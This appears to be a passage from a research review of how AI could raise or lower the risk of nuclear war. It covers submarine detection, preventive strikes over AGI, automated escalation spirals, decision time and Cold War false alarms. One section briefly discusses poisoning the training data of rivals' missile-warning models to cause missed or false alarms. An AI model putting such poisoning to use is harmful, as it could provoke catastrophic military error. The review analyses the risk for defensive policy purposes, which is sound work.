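Benjamin Zala of Monash University reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a 2024 article on first-strike incentives, summarised in Toni Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), he argues that "strategic non-nuclear weapons" (precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons) already make deterrence more fragile and signals in a crisis harder to read. In his view, AI adds two sets of risks, one from automating the decision to use a nuclear or strategic non-nuclear weapon,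 and the other from letting AI inform the humans who decide, above all through early warning.

Zala argues that the structural change began without AI and that AI makes it worse. Zala also wants risk assessments to cover allies without nuclear weapons, because they also supply warning data and own some of the relevant missiles.

Zala also sees a way for AI to reduce the danger. Software that detects anomalies, such as the same vessels repeatedly appearing near a submarine's route, could make a state more confident that its forces would survive an attack. Zala proposes that militaries use AI-assisted warning for tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres. If a false alarm makes a launcher move, the mistake wastes some fuel but can be reversed, unlike a missile launch.

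### Why the forces may stay hidden

In *The end of MAD?*, Charles Glaser (2025) disagrees with Lieber and Press about where technology is heading. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The article introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and finds overall that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

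Much of the disagreement is about what a state can do to hide its nuclear forces. In the same issue, Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet programme to build a mobile intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even in the sharpest satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Generative AI could similarly produce fake radio transmissions, and a state could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

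Such tricks are particularly hard for machine learning to handle, because a model learns from examples and a careful state can withhold them by keeping its best disguises out of peacetime exercises. The attacker would then see them for the first time in the hours before a nuclear war, with no time to retrain the model. A disguise that fools the software in one place may also fool it everywhere else. In the earlier example of a shared method, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of facing no retaliation and a 10 percent chance of facing retaliation from the entire arsenal.

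Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10–20 centimetres on the surface, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies suggested as ways to expose missile submarines. The only one that improved detection was AI that processes the output of passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes. Sanchez calls these gains evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

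Rose Gottemoeller, by contrast, warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2021) that new sensors and the analysis of very large datasets may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, so that states could no longer be sure of being able to retaliate. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that such periods of vulnerability could recur. But they stress that an attacker would need to find every submarine and every launcher at the same moment, and say that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

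On the published evidence, Glaser's side has the stronger technical argument about submarines. The case is less clear for missiles on trucks, especially in small numbers. The main weakness in the optimistic forecasts is the assumption that countermeasures will keep pace with advances in detection, as they have in the past. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a sudden leap in AI could give one side new methods before the other had time to respond. Forecasts that reach decades ahead are also less reliable if AI speeds up the relevant research.

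### Why belief matters as much as capability

Lalwani imagines an aide telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have reason to doubt this, because nobody could have tested the system in a real war and one mistake would be catastrophic. This doubt strongly restrains the attacker.

An attacker needs near-certainty before it acts, but this offers little comfort to the defender, who has to plan for a rival that might be less cautious. The defender needs only a suspicion to put its missiles on alert, whether or not the rival's surveillance works. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the satellites the United States and China are launching for routine military purposes could arouse such suspicion.

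Fear of falling behind may also lead a state to automate more of its own nuclear forces, according to Su and colleagues. Michael Horowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain.

Some of the technology that causes the fear could also relieve it. Fetter and Sankaran think large groups of small satellites, which are hard to destroy, could make warning, navigation and communication with nuclear forces more robust. Better information about a rival's arsenal may also prevent the worst-case guesses that feed an arms race. Lieber and Press are more pessimistic about arms racing. They argue that a modern military also needs the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces for conventional war, so the United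 States will keep improving them whether or not it wants to threaten anyone's arsenal.

### Shifts in the balance of power

Kroenig thinks this debate focuses on the wrong danger. In *Will disruptive technology cause nuclear war?*, Kroenig and Bharath Gopalaswamy (2018) argued that new technology is more likely to cause nuclear conflict by upsetting the balance of power than by exposing second-strike forces. Kroenig's 2021 article develops this argument. If AI-guided drone swarms convinced Russia that it could seize territory in Eastern Europe, or convinced China that it could take Taiwan before American forces arrived, either might attack. The United States might come to the victim's defence, and the resulting war could turn nuclear even if no one had found any hidden missiles.

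The argument draws on the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in political science. War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on who would win could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. They fail to reach one when they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. New weapons make strength harder to judge and can quickly change the balance between rivals. Kroenig adds that rough equality between rivals tends to go with conflict and clear superiority with peace, which contradicts the common assumption that nuclear parity is stabilising.

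Kroenig therefore argues that the effect of AI depends on who has it. In his view, the United States and its allies are broadly content with the international order and would use an advantage to deter attacks, while Russia and China want to revise that order and might use an advantage to do so. As evidence, he cites a dataset in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He recommends that the United States keep its lead and deny the technology to rivals.

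Kroenig is right that a nuclear war is more likely to start from a regional war than from a surprise attack. By the tests given earlier, more frequent regional wars would be a structural change, because they would create triggers for many deliberate, inadvertent and accidental pathways to nuclear war. Any technology that tipped the local balance would have the same effect, so the change is not specific to AI.

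The policy conclusion is shakier, because it holds only if Russia and China believe that the United States will not exploit its lead. Kroenig's own description of them as dissatisfied rivals suggests that they will not believe this. The bargaining model can also be used against the conclusion, since a state that expects to be much weaker in ten years has a reason to fight now, even if the state overtaking it is peaceful.

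### Attacking before a rival's lead becomes decisive

Some writers apply this logic to AI itself. They suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other state. A government that expected its rival to build AGI first might attack to prevent it.

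*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes escalating steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It could begin with espionage, then quietly sabotage the rival's training runs, as the Stuxnet virus sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. In dire circumstances it might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and burying them would raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. The nuclear danger comes from how a nuclear-armed state would respond to being targeted.

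Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that two conditions must hold for a state to have an incentive to strike a rival that leads in AGI development. The state must believe that AGI would be decisive, and the rival must be unable to promise convincingly that it will not use AGI to dominate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the second condition as a game. State A sends a signal about its intentions, and State B decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If B holds back, A gains the decisive advantage. In effect, B compares what it would lose by fighting now with what it would lose if A abused its power, multiplied by the chance that A would.

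In the economist David Tan's formal model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), "preemption" means deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking the rival. The model still helps to explain why a state might not slow down, and so why its rival might become desperate.

In a simplified version, again with invented numbers, two states are racing to build AGI. It costs 10 to deploy, is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 1,000, whichever state caused it.

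- A state that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 − 10 = −240.
- A state that lets its rival deploy first can expect −0.3 × 1,000 = −300.

Both outcomes are terrible, but deploying first is less bad. The disaster contributes −300 to both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If each state lost 3,000 in the disaster, the figures would be −840 and −900, and the choice would be the same. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states deploy despite expecting a loss, and shows that this range widens as the disaster gets worse.

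The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, the disaster harms both sides equally, and the race has already started, so a state that waits can expect its rival to go ahead. If both states could stop, each would get zero, far better than −240. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which states choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can hold if the risk is large enough compared with the prize. A nuclear standoff also differs from Tan's race because a government that holds its fire avoids provoking the retaliation that would destroy it, so the size of the disaster does deter it from striking.

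Most people who have studied preventive war over AGI consider it unlikely. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms, and think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) treats the idea of a disarming preventive strike as an example of technologists' hype.

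*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also gives reasons for doubt, namely that policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction and that destroying a rival's whole AI programme may be impossible. But it adds that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Policymakers would then no longer dismiss the threat as science fiction.

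Of all the arguments about striking first, this one most plausibly describes a new risk. States have long fought preventive wars, but this motive and these targets would not exist without AI. The usual safeguards, such as hiding missiles better, would not reassure a government that a data centre abroad is harmless. It would need a way to verify what the rival was training, or a promise it could trust.

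Even so, the danger depends on who is right in the older dispute about counterforce, because an AI lead is decisive against a nuclear-armed state only if it removes that state's ability to retaliate. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), argues that a wide enough gap could do this. If Glaser and Sanchez are right, the state that loses the AI race will still be able to retaliate with its submarines, so it will have much less reason to start a war over the race.

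## Theoretical arguments about speed, mixed-use systems and misjudgement

The arguments about striking first concern a government that decides to attack, but a nuclear war could also begin between two governments that would both rather avoid one. A conventional strike might damage something the victim's nuclear forces depend on, the fighting might move faster than leaders can follow, or a leader might misread what is happening. Strategists worried about all three dangers long before any military used machine learning, so the question here is what learned models add to them.

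### How a conventional strike can look like a nuclear one

The political scientist Barry Posen set out the basic argument in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). In a conventional war with the Soviet Union, NATO would have wanted to destroy air-defence radars to protect its aircraft, and to sink submarines that threatened its ships. Some of those radars also helped protect Soviet nuclear forces, and some of the submarines carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders who lost both might have concluded that NATO was dismantling their deterrent, even if NATO only meant to win the conventional war.

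*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) reports that Posen traced inadvertent escalation to three causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which a step that makes one state safer makes its rival less safe. The second is the fog of war, which leaves commanders unsure what the enemy is doing and why. The third is offensive doctrine, because a military that plans to win by striking deep will attack radars and command posts early.

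James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace extended the argument to the satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan, for example, China would have a sound military reason to disable an American early-warning satellite, because these satellites help missile defences intercept Chinese conventional missiles. The same satellite would also warn Washington of a nuclear attack.

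Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, identifies two new ways such a strike could lead to nuclear use. In "misinterpreted warning", American leaders take the loss of the satellite as preparation for a nuclear attack. In the "damage-limitation window", they may understand China's purpose correctly but worry that, if the war later turned nuclear, they could no longer limit the damage with missile defences and strikes on Chinese launchers. They therefore feel pressure to act while they still can. Better communication between the two governments would help prevent the misinterpretation but would do little to relieve this pressure.

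How much should the loss of a satellite alarm a government? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a rough idea. Let p be the government's earlier estimate of the chance that its rival is preparing a nuclear first strike. Suppose a rival with that plan would attack the satellite 90 per cent of the time, and a rival fighting a purely conventional war would do so with probability c. Then:

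Belief after the attack = (p × 0.9) ÷ (p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × c)

| Belief before the attack (p) | Belief afterwards if conventional wars rarely involve such attacks (c = 10%) | Belief afterwards if they usually do (c = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 3% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% |

If both sides expect attacks on mixed-use satellites in a conventional war, a single attack is weak evidence of nuclear intentions. But there would be more such attacks, and each would leave a gap in the victim's warning coverage. Acton (2019) stresses in *For Better or for Worse* that these attacks degrade the victim's nuclear command system whatever the attacker intended.

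The earlier belief matters just as much, which connects entanglement to the fear of AI-assisted counterforce. If China came to think that American software could find its mobile missiles, it would think a first strike more likely from the outset. Losing a radar might then raise its estimate from 10 to 50 per cent, instead of from 2 to 16.

In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa reject the theory that these systems are destabilizing. They argue that it relies on the "use it or lose it" logic that Kroenig disputes elsewhere, and that states have often used dual-capable systems without starting a nuclear war. They also think such systems may strengthen deterrence.

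The historical record counts against the idea that escalation is the normal result, but most of the wars in which states used dual-capable weapons were against opponents without nuclear weapons. Acton's argument is also more about shared warning and communications systems than about missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. To estimate the probability of the escalation he describes, researchers would need to know how nuclear-armed states react when another nuclear-armed state attacks those systems, and there are hardly any cases to study.

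### What AI adds to entanglement

Johnson's model applies Posen's three causes to AI. AI-assisted counterforce worsens the security dilemma, even if the state that has it plans only conventional missions. A military that fights with AI also comes to depend on the sensors and data links that supply the AI. This gives its rival a reason to attack those links first, and some of them may also serve nuclear forces.

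Misperceptions of military AI also affect nuclear risk. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compares this with Soviet concerns about a missile gap during the Cold War. He also builds on the strategist Herman Kahn's description of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson thinks AI adds rungs whose position the two sides have never agreed on. For example, one government may regard a swarm of unarmed drones over a missile base as routine reconnaissance, while the other sees it as the start of an attack.

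Johnson sorts the dangers into old pathways, such as an overzealous commander with advance authority to fire, and new ones, such as AI-assisted targeting, drone swarms, AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. Most of the pathways Johnson calls new fail the test for a new risk, as did most of the dangers Maas and colleagues listed. Johnson concedes that the new information tools do not fundamentally change the premise on which states escalate.

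A learned model could make one mistake that comes closer to being new. A targeting program might learn from past exercises that destroying a certain kind of communications station wins battles, while nothing in its training data marks the station's nuclear role. It would then repeatedly recommend attacking such stations in every theatre where the military used the program. But human planners can also overlook a nuclear role, and an up-to-date list of prohibited targets would stop both errors, so the program mainly worsens an old risk.

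AI could also make entanglement less dangerous. Johnson suggests that better warning software could help China distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons in an incoming attack. This would be hard with missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, because they look the same in flight with either one. The software would have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether crews had recently taken warheads out of storage.

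### Less time to decide

A leader warned of a nuclear attack must decide how to respond in the time left after officers have assessed the warning and allowed for sending an order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15–30 minutes. It says hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten.

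It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. A glide weapon with conventional guidance software would still be difficult to detect, and submarines could already shorten warning times during the Cold War.

AI has a more distinctive effect on the pace of conventional war. If software can choose targets in minutes, a state might lose in a day the bases and radars it would once have lost in a week, but its diplomats would still need time to draft a proposal and get an answer. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and officials had time to discard them.

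Shorter decision times also create pressure to automate. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 argument by Lowther and McGiffin that the United States may need an automated strategic response system based on AI. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, no leader would hand over the launch decision, because politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. This argument is plausible for nuclear launch, but less so for smaller decisions such as scattering aircraft or returning fire at sea, which a government could automate without feeling that it had given up control.

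### When two automated forces react to each other

These smaller decisions can combine badly, like the two rivals' automatic alerts in the earlier example, and the effect can grow with each exchange. Suppose two rivals patrol the same strait, and each uses software that responds to the other's drones in a fixed proportion. One side sends ten drones. The other side's program sends 1.5 drones for each one it detects, so it launches 15. The first side's program is more cautious and sends only 0.8 for each, so it responds with 12. At this rate, the first side's initial ten drones grow to 62 after ten exchanges.

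Whether the numbers grow depends on the product of the two proportions, here 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The confrontation grows if the product is above one and fades if it is below one. If the first proportion were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the product would be 0.96, and the number of drones would fall from ten to about seven after ten exchanges. The cautious side cannot tell from its own software alone which will happen, because the product also depends on a number that its rival keeps secret.

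None of this requires AI. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with similar equations in the 1930s, when the reactions came from ministries and took years. Automation speeds up the exchanges. Ten exchanges at one per day would give officials ten days to notice the pattern and telephone each other, but at one per minute they would have ten minutes.

Engineers can tell from a simple rule how strongly it will respond, but they can only estimate how a learned model will respond, and the estimate may be wrong in situations unlike the model's training data. Rivals will not share their software for a joint test, so, as the AI Frontiers commentary points out, the two systems will probably first interact in a real confrontation.

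Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, illustrates the danger with a fictional "2030 Flash War". A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's software treats the collision as deliberate and recommends countermeasures. Taiwan's systems respond by deploying coastal missiles, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours.

The first half of Johnson's story follows from how the drones operate. The second half is incomplete, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and Johnson does not explain how another nuclear power joined the fighting or who ordered the launches. Conventional escalation becomes nuclear war only if people or machines take those further steps, and a fixed cap on automated responses could stop the escalation much earlier.

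The theory shows only that such a spiral can happen. To estimate how often it would, researchers would need to know how strongly real systems react, how often they encounter each other, and how often people interrupt them. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* lists an incident with autonomous conventional weapons as one route to nuclear war, along with the questions researchers would have to answer to judge how large the risk is.

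### Using AI to buy time

AI can also give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect that well-used automation in nuclear operations could increase reliability, reduce accidents and give decision-makers more time to think in a crisis. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes the same case for early warning, where a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and examine more data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks advances in AI could improve how American warning systems process and verify information.

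The table shows the effect with invented times, in minutes. In each pair of cases, AI shortens the assessment from ten minutes to four.

| Invented case | Warning before impact | Assessing the warning | Sending the order | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile detected early, no AI | 25 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Missile detected early, with AI | 25 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Missile detected late, no AI | 12 | 10 | 5 | none |
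| Missile detected late, with AI | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

When the state detects the missile early, the leader gains six minutes, which could be used to call the rival's capital or check another sensor. When it detects the missile late, it cannot launch before impact without AI, so it has to rely on forces that can survive an attack. The same improvement in speed makes launch on warning possible, but gives the leader only three minutes to decide. Faster analysis can therefore reduce the pressure on one state while tempting another into a more dangerous posture.

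Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, is sceptical of AI's stabilising uses because they depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. This is a fair objection to joint projects such as verifying a treaty, but a weaker one to improving warning systems, because a state can check a false alarm more thoroughly without its rival's cooperation.

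The gain in time is also easier to measure than most of the dangers in this debate. A military could time its crews with and without the software and count their mistakes. It would still have to find out whether leaders used the extra minutes to check the warning or only to review more possible responses.

### Prediction and judgement

Extra time helps only if leaders understand the decision they face. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into parts that AI affects differently. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether an object on a radar screen is a missile. Judgement means deciding what one values and which mistakes would be worse. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes human judgement and good data more important.

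Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI works best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as when a program estimates which engine parts will soon wear out. Nuclear crises meet neither condition. They also describe "premature automation", in which a clear goal tempts an organisation to automate although the data are too poor. Missile warning may fall into this category, because its goal is clear but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack with long-range missiles.

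The gap matters even if the software is very accurate. A warning model might detect every attack and give a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a calm day is one in a million, an alarm that day has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the chance on a day of severe crisis is one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. How an alarm should be interpreted therefore depends on an estimate of the rival's intentions, which no amount of sensor data can supply. A Soviet officer dismissed a false alarm in 1983 partly because he expected a real American attack to involve more than five missiles.

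Militaries can partly fill the gap with artificial data from simulations and wargames, but the model then learns the assumptions of the people who designed them. Trinkunas and Lin point out that a model restricted to classified networks may learn from different evidence than one trained on open sources, so the two could assess the same crisis differently. Human officers also lack experience of nuclear war, but they can say that a situation is unfamiliar, whereas a model may give a confident answer with no sign that the situation is unlike its training data.

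Officers cannot easily challenge an answer without knowing how it was reached. If a human analyst reports that missile crews are preparing to fire, a commander can ask which photograph led to that conclusion. A machine-learning model may be unable to give a comparable explanation. Automation bias would lead some officers to accept its answer anyway, but Trinkunas and Lin note that trust in new technology tends to swing between overconfidence and irrational scepticism. A sceptical officer could ignore a correct report that the rival was standing down.

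Accurate information can also lead to bad decisions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) describe an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for an attack. They argue that AI can push people towards nuclear use without recommending it, because it adds speed and volume to existing weaknesses of human judgement. One such weakness is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of people who would die.

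*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) relies on survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent if it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent if it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share supporting either strike rose to 40 per cent because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

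The experiments tested members of the public and involved no AI, so they cannot show how much AI would change a president's choice. But they suggest that decision-support systems could be dangerous in a way that accuracy tests would miss. A system that lists possible responses also determines what a leader compares each one with, and adding one extreme option could make a limited nuclear strike more attractive. Staff officers have always had this power, but they may choose options more carefully, or at least more openly, than software that generates 20 in a few seconds.

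Too much information makes all these problems worse. Johnson's 2021 article argues that people rely more on mental shortcuts when they have too much to read, and that AI also allows more groups to create false material. During a crisis between India and Pakistan, for example, a third party could spread a convincing false report that missiles had left their garrison. This risk existed before AI, but AI makes such reports easier to produce. The size of the risk would depend on how many false reports reached leaders and how many their intelligence services failed to catch.

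### Errors that depend on learned models

Data poisoning is more plausibly a new risk. Trinkunas and Lin observe that militaries have an incentive to degrade the data their rivals collect. The kind of error to expect depends on the attacker's motives. A nuclear-armed rival would usually want a warning model to miss its missiles, since a false alarm could provoke retaliation against it. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight would want the model to raise a false alarm.

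A rival could still cause a false alarm by accident. Training examples altered to make a model ignore one kind of launch may also change how it responds to other patterns, in ways the attacker cannot test. Officers who learned of the attack might also stop believing true warnings.

An error repeated across many systems can be just as serious, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppose three intelligence offices assess whether a rival is preparing to fire, and each wrongly says yes 5 per cent of the time. All three will be wrong together once in 8,000 assessments if their errors are unrelated, but once in 20 if a single model determines all their answers. In both cases, the leader sees three reports that appear to confirm one another.

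Human agencies can also repeat a mistake when their reports all trace back to one unreliable informant. Intelligence services know to look for a shared informant, but a shared AI model is harder to spot when each office has adapted and renamed it. Keeping at least one source of warning that doesn't use the model would limit the damage from its errors.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, is particularly concerned about AI models outside the nuclear system. He notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many more conventional networks feed into them. A language model might help an analyst summarise reports, and the summary might enter a broader assessment, which might then reach a nuclear planner who does not know that AI was involved.

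Something like the first part of this chain has already happened. In spring 2026, a false intelligence report produced with AI led US forces to make plans against a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

Shanahan accepts that some of these effects may differ little from those that existed before AI. He wants governments to trace where AI output enters the process and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The likelihood of a catastrophic chain of events is unknown, because no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

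### When rivals mean different things by deterrence

Software can also repeat an error that nobody has recognised. Zatsepina examines how Russian and Western ideas of deterrence differ. In Western usage, deterrence mainly means threatening a response to stop an opponent from acting. The Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and includes active steps to limit an opponent before or during a conflict. Russian policy combines nuclear, conventional and information measures for this purpose, and deliberately keeps opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

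Suppose Russia disperses missile launchers and jams a satellite to deter NATO. A Western model whose designers labelled such moves as preparations for war would classify them as signs of a coming attack. NATO might then raise its own alert, and a Russian model with different assumptions could misclassify that in turn, even though both models were working as designed.

Western analysts already make this mistake without software, by assuming that Russian strategists think as they do. A model could spread this assumption and hide it behind a score that looks objective. Training the model on how Russia has actually behaved could reduce the problem. However, Russia has a tradition of "reflexive control", which means shaping what opponents perceive so that those opponents choose what Russia wants. Russian strategists might use this approach on an opponent's model by staging the signals that the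 model had learned to treat as reassuring or alarming.

Zatsepina argues conceptually and makes no claims about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear decision-making. The argument is a good reason to expect misreadings, but how often they occur has to be measured. Researchers could begin by asking Russian and Western specialists to interpret the same ambiguous military moves and comparing their answers. They could then test whether interpretations from models trained in each tradition differ more often than the specialists' do.

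## Historical cases of false alarm and automation

False warnings set off nuclear alerts several times during the Cold War, decades before any military used machine learning. These cases show which pathways to nuclear use existed before AI. They also show which check stopped each alarm, which matters if AI would replace or weaken that check.

### The bear at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence. The base sounded a sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, a klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots started the engines of interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles.

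A commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth to confirm the attack, learned there was none, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. The intruder at Duluth was a bear. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who found the incident in declassified documents, points out in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that each interceptor had a single pilot. Once the aircraft was airborne, the pilot's training and determination were the only barrier to using the weapon.

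The phone call worked because people at Duluth knew which alarm they had sent, but in a later false alarm, the headquarters that sent the warning could not see what it was sending.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow entered the live warning display. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, saw the same display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

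NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the attack as false, because the test scenario imitated a real one. The error was exposed by satellites and radars that reported directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, and showed no launches. Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that officers had noticed the mismatch within a minute and rejected the warning in under six. William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded Brown's account to the president's national security adviser (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*).

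Other records are less reassuring. Documents later released by the National Security Archive indicate that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown also wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was also defending his own department's system, so his account is not conclusive.

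### Random 2s in a test message

The next failure, in 1980, came from a safety feature. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used declassified documents to reconstruct the alarm of 3 June in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The documents disagree on some details, so the times are approximate.

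| Time, 3 June 1980 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty officer sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | The crews receive orders that probably told them to shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
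| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a conference call between command posts |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
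| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different posts saw different numbers. They concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked.

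Podvig is more critical, because the officers kept following checklists prompted by a screen of random numbers even though they had direct sensor data showing no attack. He sees no good reason for raising the conference to a higher level at 2:49, when everyone already thought the data were false. According to the senators, the duty officer raised it to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat.

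Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. Starting the engines was a cautious and reversible step on 3 June, but it is harder to defend on 6 June, when NORAD already knew that its system was producing errors.

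Hart and Goldwater asked how close the United States came to launching, and many steps did remain before a launch. Podvig asked how well people used the information they had, and they were slow to use it. Podvig's question is more relevant to AI, because a decision-support system would supply the kind of display that the officers found hard to ignore. A faulty chip that inserts stray 2s produces nonsense, which people can recognize as an error. But Podvig imagines an AI program producing a polished assessment, and doubts that a call to NORAD would resolve the matter if NORAD did not know how the program had reached it.

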